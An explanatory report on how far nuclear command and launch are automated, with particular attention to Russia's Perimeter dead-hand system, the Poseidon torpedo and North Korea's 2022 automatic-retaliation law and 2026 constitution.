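# Weaker nuclear powers and the automation of nuclear command and launch

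## What happens between a warning and a launch, and which steps can a machine take?

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order to the forces that fire them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists nine states with nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Computers have been part of this work since the late 1950s.

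Deciding how much to automate is harder for some states than for others. A government that expects its leaders, communications and missiles to survive an attack can wait for a human decision, but one that doubts this may want machinery that guarantees retaliation, even if the machinery could also fire by mistake. Russia has a system close to this, and North Korea has put a promise of automatic retaliation into law.

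### The basic terms

A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Submarines on patrol are the usual example, because an enemy has to find them before attacking them. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, counts these submarines and mobile missile launchers as the part of an arsenal most likely to survive. A *counterforce strike* aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before their owner can use them, such as an American salvo against Russian missile silos. A *decapitation strike* aims to kill the leaders who can order retaliation, or to cut them off from their forces. In 1950, General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, argued that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise Soviet attack destroyed Washington (Feaver and Geers, *When the Urgency of Time and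 Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*).

States have found several ways to protect their ability to retaliate. *Launch on warning* means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land, so that the attacker hits empty silos. The United States wrote this option into its war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive (2019). *Predelegation* means that leaders authorize subordinates in advance to launch under stated conditions. President Eisenhower gave this authority in May 1957, for cases where "the urgency of time and circumstances" ruled out a decision by the president. A *dead-hand system* starts or enables retaliation when it detects an attack and cannot reach the leadership. The known example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter.

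### Five steps from sensor to missile

A nuclear response to an attack requires detection, assessment, decision, transmission and firing. The timings that follow are American because the United States has disclosed more about its chain of steps than other nuclear states have about theirs. Other countries' chains differ. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe China's as much simpler, with no Cold War hardware to refit, and India's and Pakistan's as centralised, with command hubs close to the seat of government.

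Detection is almost entirely automated. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket engine within minutes of lift-off. Ground radars then find the missile in mid-flight, about ten minutes after launch according to an estimate in Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study of American launch authority. Software works out the missile's path and passes the result to human operators for validation. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, call this software rule-based, meaning that people wrote its conditions in advance, whereas machine learning fits a program to example data. Detection was automated because missiles leave little time to respond. The radar line that the United States and Canada finished across the Arctic in 1957 was built to detect bombers. That same year, the Soviet Union developed a missile that could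 reach the United States in under thirty minutes. The missile-warning radars that followed gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive.

People assess the warning, with a good deal of machine help. Teams at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, and at US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, judge how confident they are that the tracks are real missiles heading for North America. They compare two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, a practice that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls "dual phenomenology". For example, sunlight might cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo.

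A warning system can make two kinds of error at this step: a *false positive*, which is an alarm when there is no attack, and a *false negative*, which is the absence of an alarm during a real one. In 1983 the Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles, with its highest confidence rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, put the odds of a real attack at about even, but correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that American officials worry more about false positives, while Chinese officials worry more about false negatives because they doubt that their sensors would catch a fast strike that leaves little trace. Without better sensors, a state can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. For example, requiring satellites and radar to agree makes false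 alarms rarer, but it also lets an enemy delay a real alarm by blinding the satellites.

People have guarded the decision to launch more closely than any other step. In the United States only the president can order nuclear use. Officers bring more senior people into a conference call by stages, or go straight to the president if the attack looks massive. The president can then choose from a book of prepared options, ask for something else, or wait for the missiles to land. Experts whom Knight-Boyle cites put the time for this at less than ten minutes. War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, sets out the time budget from which this figure follows. From 1979 the United States required its land-based missiles to be able to launch within thirty minutes of reliable warning. The launch sequence takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most twenty-five for detection, assessment, reaching the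 president and deciding.

At this stage, machines have mostly sorted and displayed data, though the Soviet Union tried to do more with them. The KGB developed VRYAN, a computer program that tracked the balance of forces and was to notify leaders when only a pre-emptive strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that fitted what the leadership already believed, and, according to Horowitz and colleagues, the program's output then reinforced the leaders' fears. People would still decide whether to strike, but the program had some influence on them.

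Transmission starts when the president reads a code from a card to prove their identity. A command centre, normally the one in the Pentagon, turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. This can take as little as a minute. Machines have long carried such messages, and engineers tried to make sure they would get through even if their senders did not survive. An American network that entered service in 1968 needed a person to start it, but could then deliver the order after an attack had destroyed the command centres. The United States also developed a rocket to broadcast launch codes from the air if leaders could not send them any other way, as Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*.

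Firing again requires people. Crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. On a submarine, four people have to take part, and the missiles are ready about fifteen minutes after the order. On land, five two-officer crews share control of each squadron of fifty missiles. Crews "vote" for launch by turning their keys, and two votes out of five are enough. Land-based missiles can launch within two minutes of the order's arrival, and nobody can recall or disarm them afterwards. Computers load the targets, and could reportedly switch the entire American missile force from ocean coordinates to wartime targets in ten seconds.

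### A scale of automation

A machine can therefore handle much of the chain from warning to launch without launching anything. The important difference among four arrangements is what the machine does with the authority to launch.

| The machine | What it does | Example | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Detects, sorts or recommends | Missile-warning software | In the loop |
| Transmits | Carries an order that a person has given | The American broadcast rocket | In the loop |
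| Transfers authority | Hands the launch decision to other people when set conditions hold | Perimeter, in the usual account | In the loop, but a different human |
| Launches | Orders the launch with no further human decision after someone switches it on | The doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | On the loop if someone can still stop it, otherwise out |

The phrases in the last column come from the debate about autonomous weapons. A human is *in the loop* if a person must select and authorise a target before the weapon can engage it. A human *on the loop* can stop the machine, but the machine can go ahead without that person's input. *Out of the loop* means that no person has either role. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes the first definition from a text the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012.

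A machine that transfers launch authority is hard to classify. A junior officer in a bunker who receives the power to launch is a human in the loop in the ordinary sense, but may be unable to check the machine's findings that an attack has happened and that the leaders are out of reach. Under predelegation, the commander judges whether such conditions hold, whereas in a dead-hand system the machine does, and the officer may have little left to do except obey it or refuse.

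This makes official promises about human control weaker than they sound. The Arms Control Association lists statements in favour of human control from seven nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. Russia's 2026 statement gives human involvement and judgement "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons. Such wording is hard to reconcile with a machine that launches, but much easier to reconcile with one that transfers authority. The nuclear states have not agreed on definitions that would settle what the wording permits.

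A human in the loop does not always exercise judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they relied on incorrect output from an automated radar system. Researchers call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it.

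### The always/never dilemma

All these arrangements must ensure that the weapons always fire when the legitimate authority orders it, whatever the enemy has destroyed by then, and never fire otherwise, whether by accident or on an unauthorized order. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. Cortino and Murphy describe meeting both demands as a strict requirement on the American system, while Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, considers it effectively impossible to meet both in full.

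The American voting rule, under which two of five crews are enough to launch, makes retaliation more certain but gives up most of the protection against a wrongful launch that requiring all five votes would offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each crew has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and acting on a genuine order, and that the crews act independently. If all five had to vote, the launch would go ahead only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). If two votes are enough, it goes ahead 99.95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each crew has a one-in-a-thousand chance of voting when it should not. The probability of five wrong votes is 10⁻¹⁵, while the probability of two or more is about 10⁻⁵, which is ten billion times higher.

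The United States can accept this because its crews cannot unlock the missiles without codes that arrive in the order, so a wrong vote alone cannot launch them. This protection depends on a command centre surviving long enough to send the codes, which a decapitation strike aims to prevent. A state that fears such a strike has to give lower-level officers or a machine the means to launch. Feaver and Geers point out that, under predelegation, a commander who may have to act alone must hold everything a valid order requires, and can therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below. Similarly, a dead-hand system that can produce a valid order when the leaders are dead can also produce one when they are alive and its sensors or communications have failed.

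US officials gradually came to think that "the risks outweighed the benefits" of predelegation, a former head of Strategic Command told Knight-Boyle. She dates the end of the last formal predelegation to 1992, when the commander of NORAD lost the authority to use low-yield weapons to defend American and Canadian territory. Until 1997, submarine crews still had the technical ability to fire without codes from outside. Feaver and Geers, however, wrote that the public does not know whether any predelegation remains.

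Some improvements serve both certainty and safety, but they are expensive. A second type of sensor cuts false alarms, and a submarine that can survive an attack gives its government time to find out what happened. Feaver and Geers judge that communications able to withstand every worst case would be prohibitively expensive even if engineers could build them, whereas predelegation is "essentially free". The trade-off between certainty and safety is therefore sharpest for states that cannot afford such improvements.

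### Which states count as weaker

A "weaker" nuclear power can be one whose conventional forces are inferior to those of its likely opponents, or one that is unsure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. SIPRI notes that a state that expects to lose a conventional war may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

Russia qualifies as a weaker nuclear power because its conventional forces are no match for those of the United States and its European allies together, although its nuclear arsenal is one of the two largest in the world. North Korea qualifies on both conventional and nuclear grounds, since it faces the United States and South Korea with an outdated army and a small arsenal. Pakistan qualifies mainly because India's conventional forces are larger. It also has some reason to doubt its ability to launch a second strike, because missiles take little time to cross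 between the two countries, and Saltini and colleagues report concern that Pakistan's concentrated command hubs could be single points of failure.

China belongs in the comparison only because of doubts about whether it could retaliate. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found that Chinese officials feared their warning systems would miss a sudden disarming attack. China has enlarged its arsenal a good deal since then, so the fear may have eased.

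## What has Russia automated?

Russia has automated much of the work of detecting an attack, transmitting a launch order and firing missiles from silos. Former Soviet officers disagree about whether Perimeter, the dead-hand system that Soviet engineers developed in the 1970s and early 1980s, ever automated the decision to retaliate as well. Russia has also begun testing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that would have to navigate to an enemy coast on its own.

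### Why the Soviet Union wanted a dead hand

The Soviet Union reserved the authority to launch for its top leaders. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Pavel Podvig's reference book on the Russian arsenal (2001), the Soviet leader could send a launch order only after the early-warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would have had to tell the central command post to create that signal manually, which kept the leader from starting a nuclear war alone. But under this system, an enemy who killed the leadership and destroyed the command post might escape retaliation.

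Soviet specialists had reason to worry that the country could not retaliate effectively after a full-scale attack. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) draws on interviews that Hines held with Soviet officers and weapons designers as the Cold War ended. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the missile forces' science committee, calculated that the country could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles after such an attack. The missile forces' research institute put the figure at 10 per cent. Andrian Danilevich, a general who wrote strategy for the General Staff, told Hines that planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal was enough to inflict unacceptable damage. The institute's estimate only just met that threshold, and Kalashnikov's was far below it. Poor communications were part of the problem, as a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East.

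Officers also feared an attack aimed at the leaders themselves. Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had run the missile forces' control systems, told Hines that the "Dead Hand" was meant to defeat a decapitation strike. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote the history *The Dead Hand*, gave the same motive in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). Vitalii Kataev, a defence official in the Communist Party's Central Committee, believed that the American Pershing II missiles in Europe could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, because most Soviet missiles lay beyond their range. But the Pershings arrived in 1983, and Kataev dated the first design work on the Soviet system to the mid-1960s, so they can only have strengthened an existing fear.

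### Perimeter step by step

Bruce Blair, an American researcher and former missile officer, described the system in the *New York Times* in October 1993. The best-known account of the steps it follows is Nicholas Thompson's 2009 article in *Wired*. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, presented that article as the system's public unveiling. Other accounts differ from Thompson's on several of these steps.

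A person has to switch Perimeter on. According to Podvig's book, the leader gives a command centre preliminary permission to retaliate, probably when he puts the forces on full alert. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes records of interviews with Kataev and Korobushin. Kataev described the leader lifting a block that otherwise stops the system from firing. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin answered that it was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis. He did not claim that the sensors could tell an earthquake from a bomb.

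Once the system is on, sensors look for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and air pressure, while Kataev added seismic shock. This differs from launch on warning, because a false satellite track of an approaching missile would not set off the sensors. The accounts conflict over where the sensors are and what they control. Kataev said that each command rocket had its own local trigger and sensors. Podvig's book describes a single national system for identifying an attack, whose findings count only if contact has also been lost and the leader has given permission. Kataev's version would be more dangerous, because a fault at one site could launch one rocket and the missiles linked to it.

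Perimeter then checks whether anyone is still in command, but accounts differ on how. In Thompson's account it tests for a link to the General Staff's war room, and in Podvig's for contact with the supreme commander. The retired colonel Mikhail Timoshenko said in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that it listens for the main command posts of the missile forces. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a post on the blog Russian Defense Policy, summarises his account in English. The difference matters because a broken cable can look the same as a dead leadership, and some of these links are easier to break than others.

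The waiting period is the most confusing step, because if no further signal arrives, the system shuts down in one account and launches in another. According to Thompson, the system shuts down if the link to the General Staff is alive and some time, probably between fifteen minutes and an hour, passes without further signs of attack, on the assumption that surviving officials can decide for themselves. In the original plan that Podvig's book describes, the leader could start a countdown at the first hint of an attack, and the command rockets would launch automatically if no order to stop arrived in time. Thompson's version requires evidence of an attack before anything happens, but under the original plan, a failure to deliver the stop order could have started a nuclear war.

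If the sensors have detected explosions and the link is dead, launch authority passes to officers on duty in a protected bunker. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, places three officers deep beneath the Ural Mountains. Podvig's book mentions an unfinished command centre inside Yamantau, a mountain in the Urals, but suggests only that designers may have reserved the guaranteed-launch function for it. According to Podvig's book, the central command post could also launch with its own codes if it survived.

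The officers fire the command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets broadcast the launch order and the unlocking codes over the missile fields for twenty to fifty minutes. By Korobushin's figures, their silos could withstand more than twice the blast pressure that ordinary Soviet missile silos could. Perimeter belonged to a larger set of backups that included a command aircraft trailing an eight-kilometre antenna and similar rockets on mobile launchers.

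Missiles in silos can launch on this signal without any action by their crews, unlike American land-based missiles, whose crews must turn their keys. So under Perimeter, the officers in the bunker are the last people who could refuse to launch the silo missiles.

### Was a fully automatic version built?

The witnesses' accounts differ mainly on the officers in the bunker. Korobushin and Kataev did not mention them. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed a trigger that would need no such officers, but that the military leadership had rejected it.

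| Account | Automatic trigger | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, missile forces | Built | In place in 1992, but switched off outside a crisis |
| Kataev, Central Committee | Built | Working by the early 1980s |
| Surikov, missile designer | Designed | Marshal Akhromeev rejected it |
| Danilevich, General Staff | Considered | Rejected as too dangerous |
| Podvig's book, drawing largely on Blair | Planned | Rejected; a person must order the rockets to launch |
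| Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* | Considered | The military chose a version with duty officers |
| Timoshenko, retired colonel | Built | Removed from duty in 1995 |

Surikov gave the strongest testimony against the claim that the automatic version entered service. He had no obvious reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and his account is detailed. He said that his institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry both approved the design, but that Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. If Hines and colleagues recorded this correctly, Korobushin, who insisted that the automatic system existed, had persuaded Akhromeev to reject it.

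Korobushin spent ten years as first deputy chief of staff of the missile forces and knew the equipment better than most people. But some of his other categorical statements were doubtful. For example, he said that the Soviet military had never considered limited nuclear strikes, even in theory, but Danilevich described in some detail how the General Staff had worked on them from about 1980. Kataev's support is not fully independent, because Korobushin's interview took place in Kataev's office and Kataev joined in. Hines and colleagues generally tried to interview people separately, to keep one man's memory from shaping another's.

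Danilevich's evidence is not entirely clear. He first described rockets that launched after seismic readings showed a massive strike, and compared them with the American broadcast rocket. When Hines pointed out that somebody had to press a button to launch the American one, Danilevich agreed. He then said that the Soviet Union had explored a fully automatic system but dropped it because it could cause "accidental nuclear war with unpredictable consequences". He probably meant that the rockets existed but the General Staff had refused to let sensors launch them.

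The two sides may partly be describing the same system. If sensors unlock the rockets and three officers fire them, nobody in Moscow gives the order and no missile crew turns a key. An officer responsible for the missile forces might well call that automatic. But this would not explain why Korobushin told Hines that there was "no need for anyone to push a button".

Hines concluded that the Soviet Union very probably deployed the command rockets. He thought the automatic trigger had reached the design stage and possibly prototype testing, but it was unclear to him whether it was ever fully deployed. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya 2009), which published the interviews, also left the question open. According to Podvig's book, the automatic version "by all indications" never entered service, because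 its designers could not be sure of stopping the countdown once it had begun.

The evidence favours Podvig's conclusion, but it comes from fewer independent sources than it seems to. The book's notes credit Blair for most of its account of Russian command, and also cite Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on the system. Yarynich was also a main source for Hoffman and Thompson, so much of the agreement among Western writers about the men in the bunker comes from one well-placed and unusually open officer. Surikov and Danilevich matter because each told Hines, separately from Yarynich, that the Soviet Union had rejected the automatic version, although neither mentioned the bunker.

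### Is Perimeter in service today?

Perimeter probably entered service in the mid-1980s. Hoffman and Beudot give 1985, while *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) gives 1986, based on the Russian defence ministry's website. Timoshenko wrote that Russia removed Perimeter from duty in June 1995 as part of the START I arms treaty. The blog summarising his article put a question mark next to the treaty explanation.

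If Russia did remove Perimeter, it later brought the system back. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said it was working and had been improved. A serving commander is a strong source for the system's existence, although he has a reason to make enemies believe in it. Yesin did not describe any sensors or explain how the system is activated, so his remarks fit a backup radio system under human control as well as they fit a dead hand.

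Press reports have often gone beyond this evidence. The National Interest's *Meet "Dead Hand"* (2019) described a Cold War system that would launch missiles without a human pushing the button, and suggested that it might be back and "deadlier than ever". The Moscow Times (2020) also described a system that would trigger missile launches automatically. Neither report adds a new witness to those Hines interviewed. A RAND study of accidental war more carefully describes a system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, a description that holds even if junior officers make the final decision.

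### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

The Soviet government never explained its silence about Perimeter. The silence seems odd because a threat of retaliation cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it. Former officers explained the silence to Thompson by saying that the system was meant partly for the Soviet Union's own leaders, because it would relieve them of the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

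Korobushin's timings show how strong that pressure could be. Satellites would detect American missiles about thirty minutes before impact, but the Soviet military did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar also detected them, about fourteen minutes before the first warhead landed. Sending the order to every launch site took thirteen seconds, and the missiles needed sixty seconds to get ready. That left the leadership less than thirteen minutes to decide whether to launch before the warheads arrived.

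With Perimeter on, a leader who received a warning of attack could wait to see whether it was true, because retaliation could follow even if he died. If the warning was false, no warheads would land and the sensors would detect nothing. Podvig's book supports this explanation, since it reports that even the automatic version that the military rejected was meant to guarantee retaliation while leaving time to cancel if the first signal proved false. A system with this purpose could work even if the Americans didn't know about it.

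Perimeter could not remove all of the pressure to launch on warning, because it could use only the missiles that survived an attack. Yesin said in 2018 that Russia would have few left by the time the system was used. A leader who wanted to hit back with the whole arsenal would still have to launch on warning, and Korobushin said that the Soviet Union had spent billions of roubles preparing to do so. Perimeter made waiting less risky, but it is hard to know how much difference that would have made to a frightened leader.

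Secrecy may have had simpler causes as well. Danilevich told Hines that the leadership publicly threatened to answer a single nuclear weapon with full force, to convince the Americans that retaliation was inevitable. He called these threats propaganda that the leadership would not have carried out. A government that relied on such declarations may have seen little need to reveal its machinery. Secrecy also protected that machinery, since an enemy who knew about the bunker and the command rockets could try to destroy or jam them first.

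### Warning, command and artificial intelligence

The removal of people from Russian missile warning is better documented than their removal from the launch decision. According to Ryabikhin, designers first planned to give the Soviet warning satellites an automatic channel and a visual one that would let an operator judge the images. They later eliminated the visual channel, arguing that highly qualified specialists had written the algorithm and tested it repeatedly, while operators had less training and could be swayed by emotion.

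This argument is reasonable for errors that the specialists foresaw, but weaker for those they did not, such as the one behind the false alarm of 1983. An officer's doubts were useful then because the software had assigned high confidence to the warning. In the procedure that Podvig's book describes, duty officers at the command posts still assess a warning with whatever other information they have. Under this procedure, however, if the number of signs of attack passes a set minimum, the signal may go straight to the highest level without waiting for their confirmation.

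The ordinary command system, Kazbek, still requires people. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal, and at least two of the three must send a code before the missile forces can use nuclear weapons. According to Timoshenko, the system was in poor condition after the Soviet collapse. Its service life ended in 1993, most of the factories that made its microelectronics were by then in other countries, and Russia barred imported parts for fear of hidden bugs. Few specialists who understood the whole system remained.

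Russia has since rebuilt much of its nuclear command system. A new national command centre, with a separate section for nuclear forces, opened in December 2014. The missile forces planned to introduce, after 2016, parts of a fifth generation of command equipment that can send orders directly to individual launchers, though this does not mean that a machine gives the orders. In November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was. Sending orders directly to launchers saves time and reduces the number of posts that an enemy can destroy to block an order, but it may also reduce the number of officers who could notice a mistake.

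There is very little evidence that these systems use artificial intelligence. Ryabikhin mentions that AI software may run the central part of Perimeter, but he calls this unconfirmed and writes that the system's characteristics and capabilities are unknown. The known sequence doesn't require AI, because a few written conditions are enough to check whether the system is on, whether bombs have exploded and whether the General Staff still answers. Russia may have added newer software when it improved Perimeter, but neither Yesin nor Karakayev is on record as saying so.

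### Poseidon

Poseidon, an unmanned torpedo, uses automation after a launch decision. It is about 24 metres long, with a small nuclear reactor for propulsion and a nuclear warhead. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives its reported range as 10,000 kilometres and its maximum depth as 1,000 metres. The National Interest wrote of a 100-megaton warhead, while an unnamed defence source quoted by the Russian state news agency TASS in 2018 put the yield at up to two megatons.

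A submarine releases Poseidon with a booster engine, and the reactor then has to start. The torpedo must run the reactor, hold its depth, avoid the seabed and other obstacles, and find its target without satellite navigation, since radio signals fade quickly in seawater. Fixed rules and a good inertial guidance system could do much of this, as they do in older torpedoes and cruise missiles. But Poseidon would be on its own for an unusually long time. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a 10,000-kilometre voyage would take just over four days.

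Russia would probably be unable to contact a Poseidon for most of that time. Even very low-frequency radio, which navies use to contact submarines, penetrates only tens of metres of water. Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled either, but they land within about half an hour. Two governments could agree to stop a war while a Poseidon was still days from the coast. Russia has not disclosed whether the torpedo rises at intervals to receive an order to stop.

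Russia has not published who may authorise the release of a Poseidon. It is most likely the president, through the same chain of command as for other nuclear weapons, with the submarine's crew carrying out the order. There is no public evidence that Perimeter can release a Poseidon. Poseidon therefore differs from an automated launch in that people choose the target and decide to fire, and the weapon then travels to the target autonomously.

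Poseidon has moved slowly towards service. Construction of *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine of a class built to carry it, began in July 2014, and the navy expected the vessel in 2020. In late October 2025 Putin announced a successful test in which a submarine launched the torpedo and the torpedo's reactor ran "for a certain period of time", which does not establish how far it travelled. The shipyard launched *Khabarovsk* on 1 November. Russian military blogs reported that the submarine put to sea for trials on 17 August 2026, but neither the shipyard nor state media had confirmed the voyage when Nilsen wrote the next day.

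*Khabarovsk* can reportedly carry six Poseidons and will join the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is still building a base for them. A second submarine, *Orenburg*, is under construction. An expert quoted in Nilsen's newspaper, the *Barents Observer*, considers Poseidon primarily a psychological weapon.

Missile defence explains Poseidon better than the threat of decapitation does. In March 2018 Putin presented it as one of several weapons developed in response to American missile defences, which the United States had expanded after leaving the treaty that limited them. Poseidon is a torpedo, so missile interceptors cannot stop it, however many the United States builds. It is little help to a country whose leaders are dead, because somebody still has to order its release. A submarine carrying it might survive an attack that killed the leadership, but so might Russia's existing ballistic-missile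 submarines, which can strike far sooner. Poseidon would help against decapitation only if the submarine's crew had authority to act without Moscow, or if a system like Perimeter could give them the order.

Perimeter can send a launch order after the leaders have died, but the missiles that receive it still have to get past American defences. A Russian planner could worry that a first strike would destroy most of the arsenal and leave a retaliation small enough for those defences to handle.

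## What does North Korea's promise of automatic retaliation mean?

Unlike the Soviet Union, which kept Perimeter secret, North Korea has publicly promised automatic retaliation, but it has revealed no machine that could carry it out. The promise is in a law on nuclear forces that North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, adopted on 8 September 2022. A new constitution, made public in May 2026, contains a separate rule on who may use nuclear weapons. Some news organisations then wrongly reported that the constitution ordered an automatic strike.

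### The 2022 law

North Korea had disclosed little about its nuclear command before 2022. Myeongguk Cheon, writing for the Nautilus Institute, identified only two relevant steps: a reorganisation of the military and a 2013 law that gave Kim Jong Un, as supreme commander, the final say over nuclear use. The 2022 law, which has eleven sections, replaced the 2013 one. NK News' *North Korea’s new nuclear law drives nail in the coffin of denuclearization* describes its passages on command and control as the most detailed the country had issued.

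The official English version of the law is *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022), from the state news agency KCNA. Article 3 has three clauses on command. The first gives Kim "monolithic command" of the nuclear forces and "all decisive powers" over the weapons, as quoted in TASS's *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status*. The second creates a state nuclear command organisation, whose members Kim appoints and who help him make decisions about nuclear weapons and carry them out.

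The third clause promises a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if the command and control system is "placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces". The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* reproduces this wording from KCNA. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, quotes a further condition, that the strike must follow an "operation plan decided in advance". The targets include the place the attack came from and the enemy's command, according to South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu's clause-by-clause reading of the article in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*.

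The trigger is danger to the command system, which covers much more than Kim's death. A missile that hit a command bunker while Kim was elsewhere could meet the condition, and so could an attack on the communications between Pyongyang and the missile units. The attack does not have to succeed or be nuclear. This threshold is much lower than Perimeter's, which in most accounts requires nuclear explosions. The clause would not apply if Kim died of a heart attack, however, because hostile forces would not have endangered the command system.

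Other parts of the law already allow Kim to strike first. According to TASS, the permitted grounds include an imminent nuclear attack, a conventional attack on the leadership and the need to take the initiative in a war. Davenport adds that an attack on important strategic targets need only be "judged to be on the horizon". Because Kim has such wide discretion, the automatic clause matters most when he can no longer give orders.

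The law does not bind Kim the way a statute binds an American president. Davenport calls the assembly that passed it largely symbolic and thinks the law is unlikely to constrain the government if circumstances change. The text is good evidence of what Kim wants his enemies and his own officers to expect, but weaker evidence of what his forces would do.

### The South Korean plans it answers

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so it plans to counter the North's arsenal with conventional weapons. One part of its strategy is missile defence. Another is Kill Chain, a counterforce plan to find North Korean missile launchers and destroy them with precision weapons before they fire. The third is Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, a plan to respond to a North Korean attack with a decapitation strike on the North's leaders and strikes on its main military facilities.

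Lee presumes that the automatic clause is meant to deter the retaliation plan. Davenport also reads it as a response to the threat of decapitation strikes, which South Korean and American forces have simulated in joint exercises. Fear of such strikes is reasonable in a state where only one man can order a launch.

The clause fits awkwardly with South Korea's retaliation plan, though. The South would carry out that plan after the North had attacked, possibly with nuclear weapons, and by then a promise of nuclear retaliation would have failed to prevent the war. The clause may be more dangerous in combination with Kill Chain, which would begin before any North Korean missile had left the ground. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, includes decision-making bodies among the targets of the two plans combined. A conventional attack meant to stop a nuclear launch could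 endanger the command system and so meet the clause's condition for a nuclear launch.

Lee argues that the law has already narrowed Seoul and Washington's choices, because they now have to consider the risk of nuclear use when weighing any military response. If he is right, the threat has had some effect whether or not the retaliation is actually automated.

### Article 89

The assembly amended the constitution on 23 March 2026. The text had been offline since March 2024, and outsiders first read the new version when South Korea's unification ministry released it in early May. The old constitution stated only that the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, a post Kim holds, commanded all the armed forces. Article 89 keeps that sentence and adds two more. These give command authority over the nuclear forces to the chairman, who "may delegate authority over the use of nuclear weapons" to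 a state nuclear command body, according to the translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*.

The amended constitution allows Kim, as chairman, to delegate but does not require him to. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) states at one point that the chairman "should" delegate, but its comparison of the old and new texts has "may also delegate". The Korean wording is also permissive, as quoted in *북한 新헌법의 의미* ("The Meaning of North Korea's New Constitution"), by Cha and Han (2026) for the Asan Institute in Seoul.

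Article 89 leaves out most of what an officer would need to know in a crisis. It sets no conditions for delegation and does not limit the delegated authority to retaliation. It also does not specify who may order a launch if Kim dies before delegating authority. The 2022 clause appears to cover that case, at least if an enemy attack kills him.

Some experts thought the article mainly concentrated power in Kim's hands. Han Ki Bum, a former deputy director of South Korean intelligence, said it enshrined Kim's exclusive right to use nuclear weapons (Huh, 2026, *North Korea's new constitution deepens split with Seoul*). That right is compatible with a power to delegate, because only Kim can decide to share his authority.

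### How the press merged two documents

| | Nuclear forces law, 2022 (Article 3) | Constitution, 2026 (Article 89) |
|---|---|---|
| Who commands the nuclear forces | Kim | Kim |
| Role of the command organisation | Assists Kim from decision to execution | Can receive authority to use nuclear weapons, if Kim delegates it |
| If an attack endangers the command system | A strike follows "automatically and immediately" | No provision |

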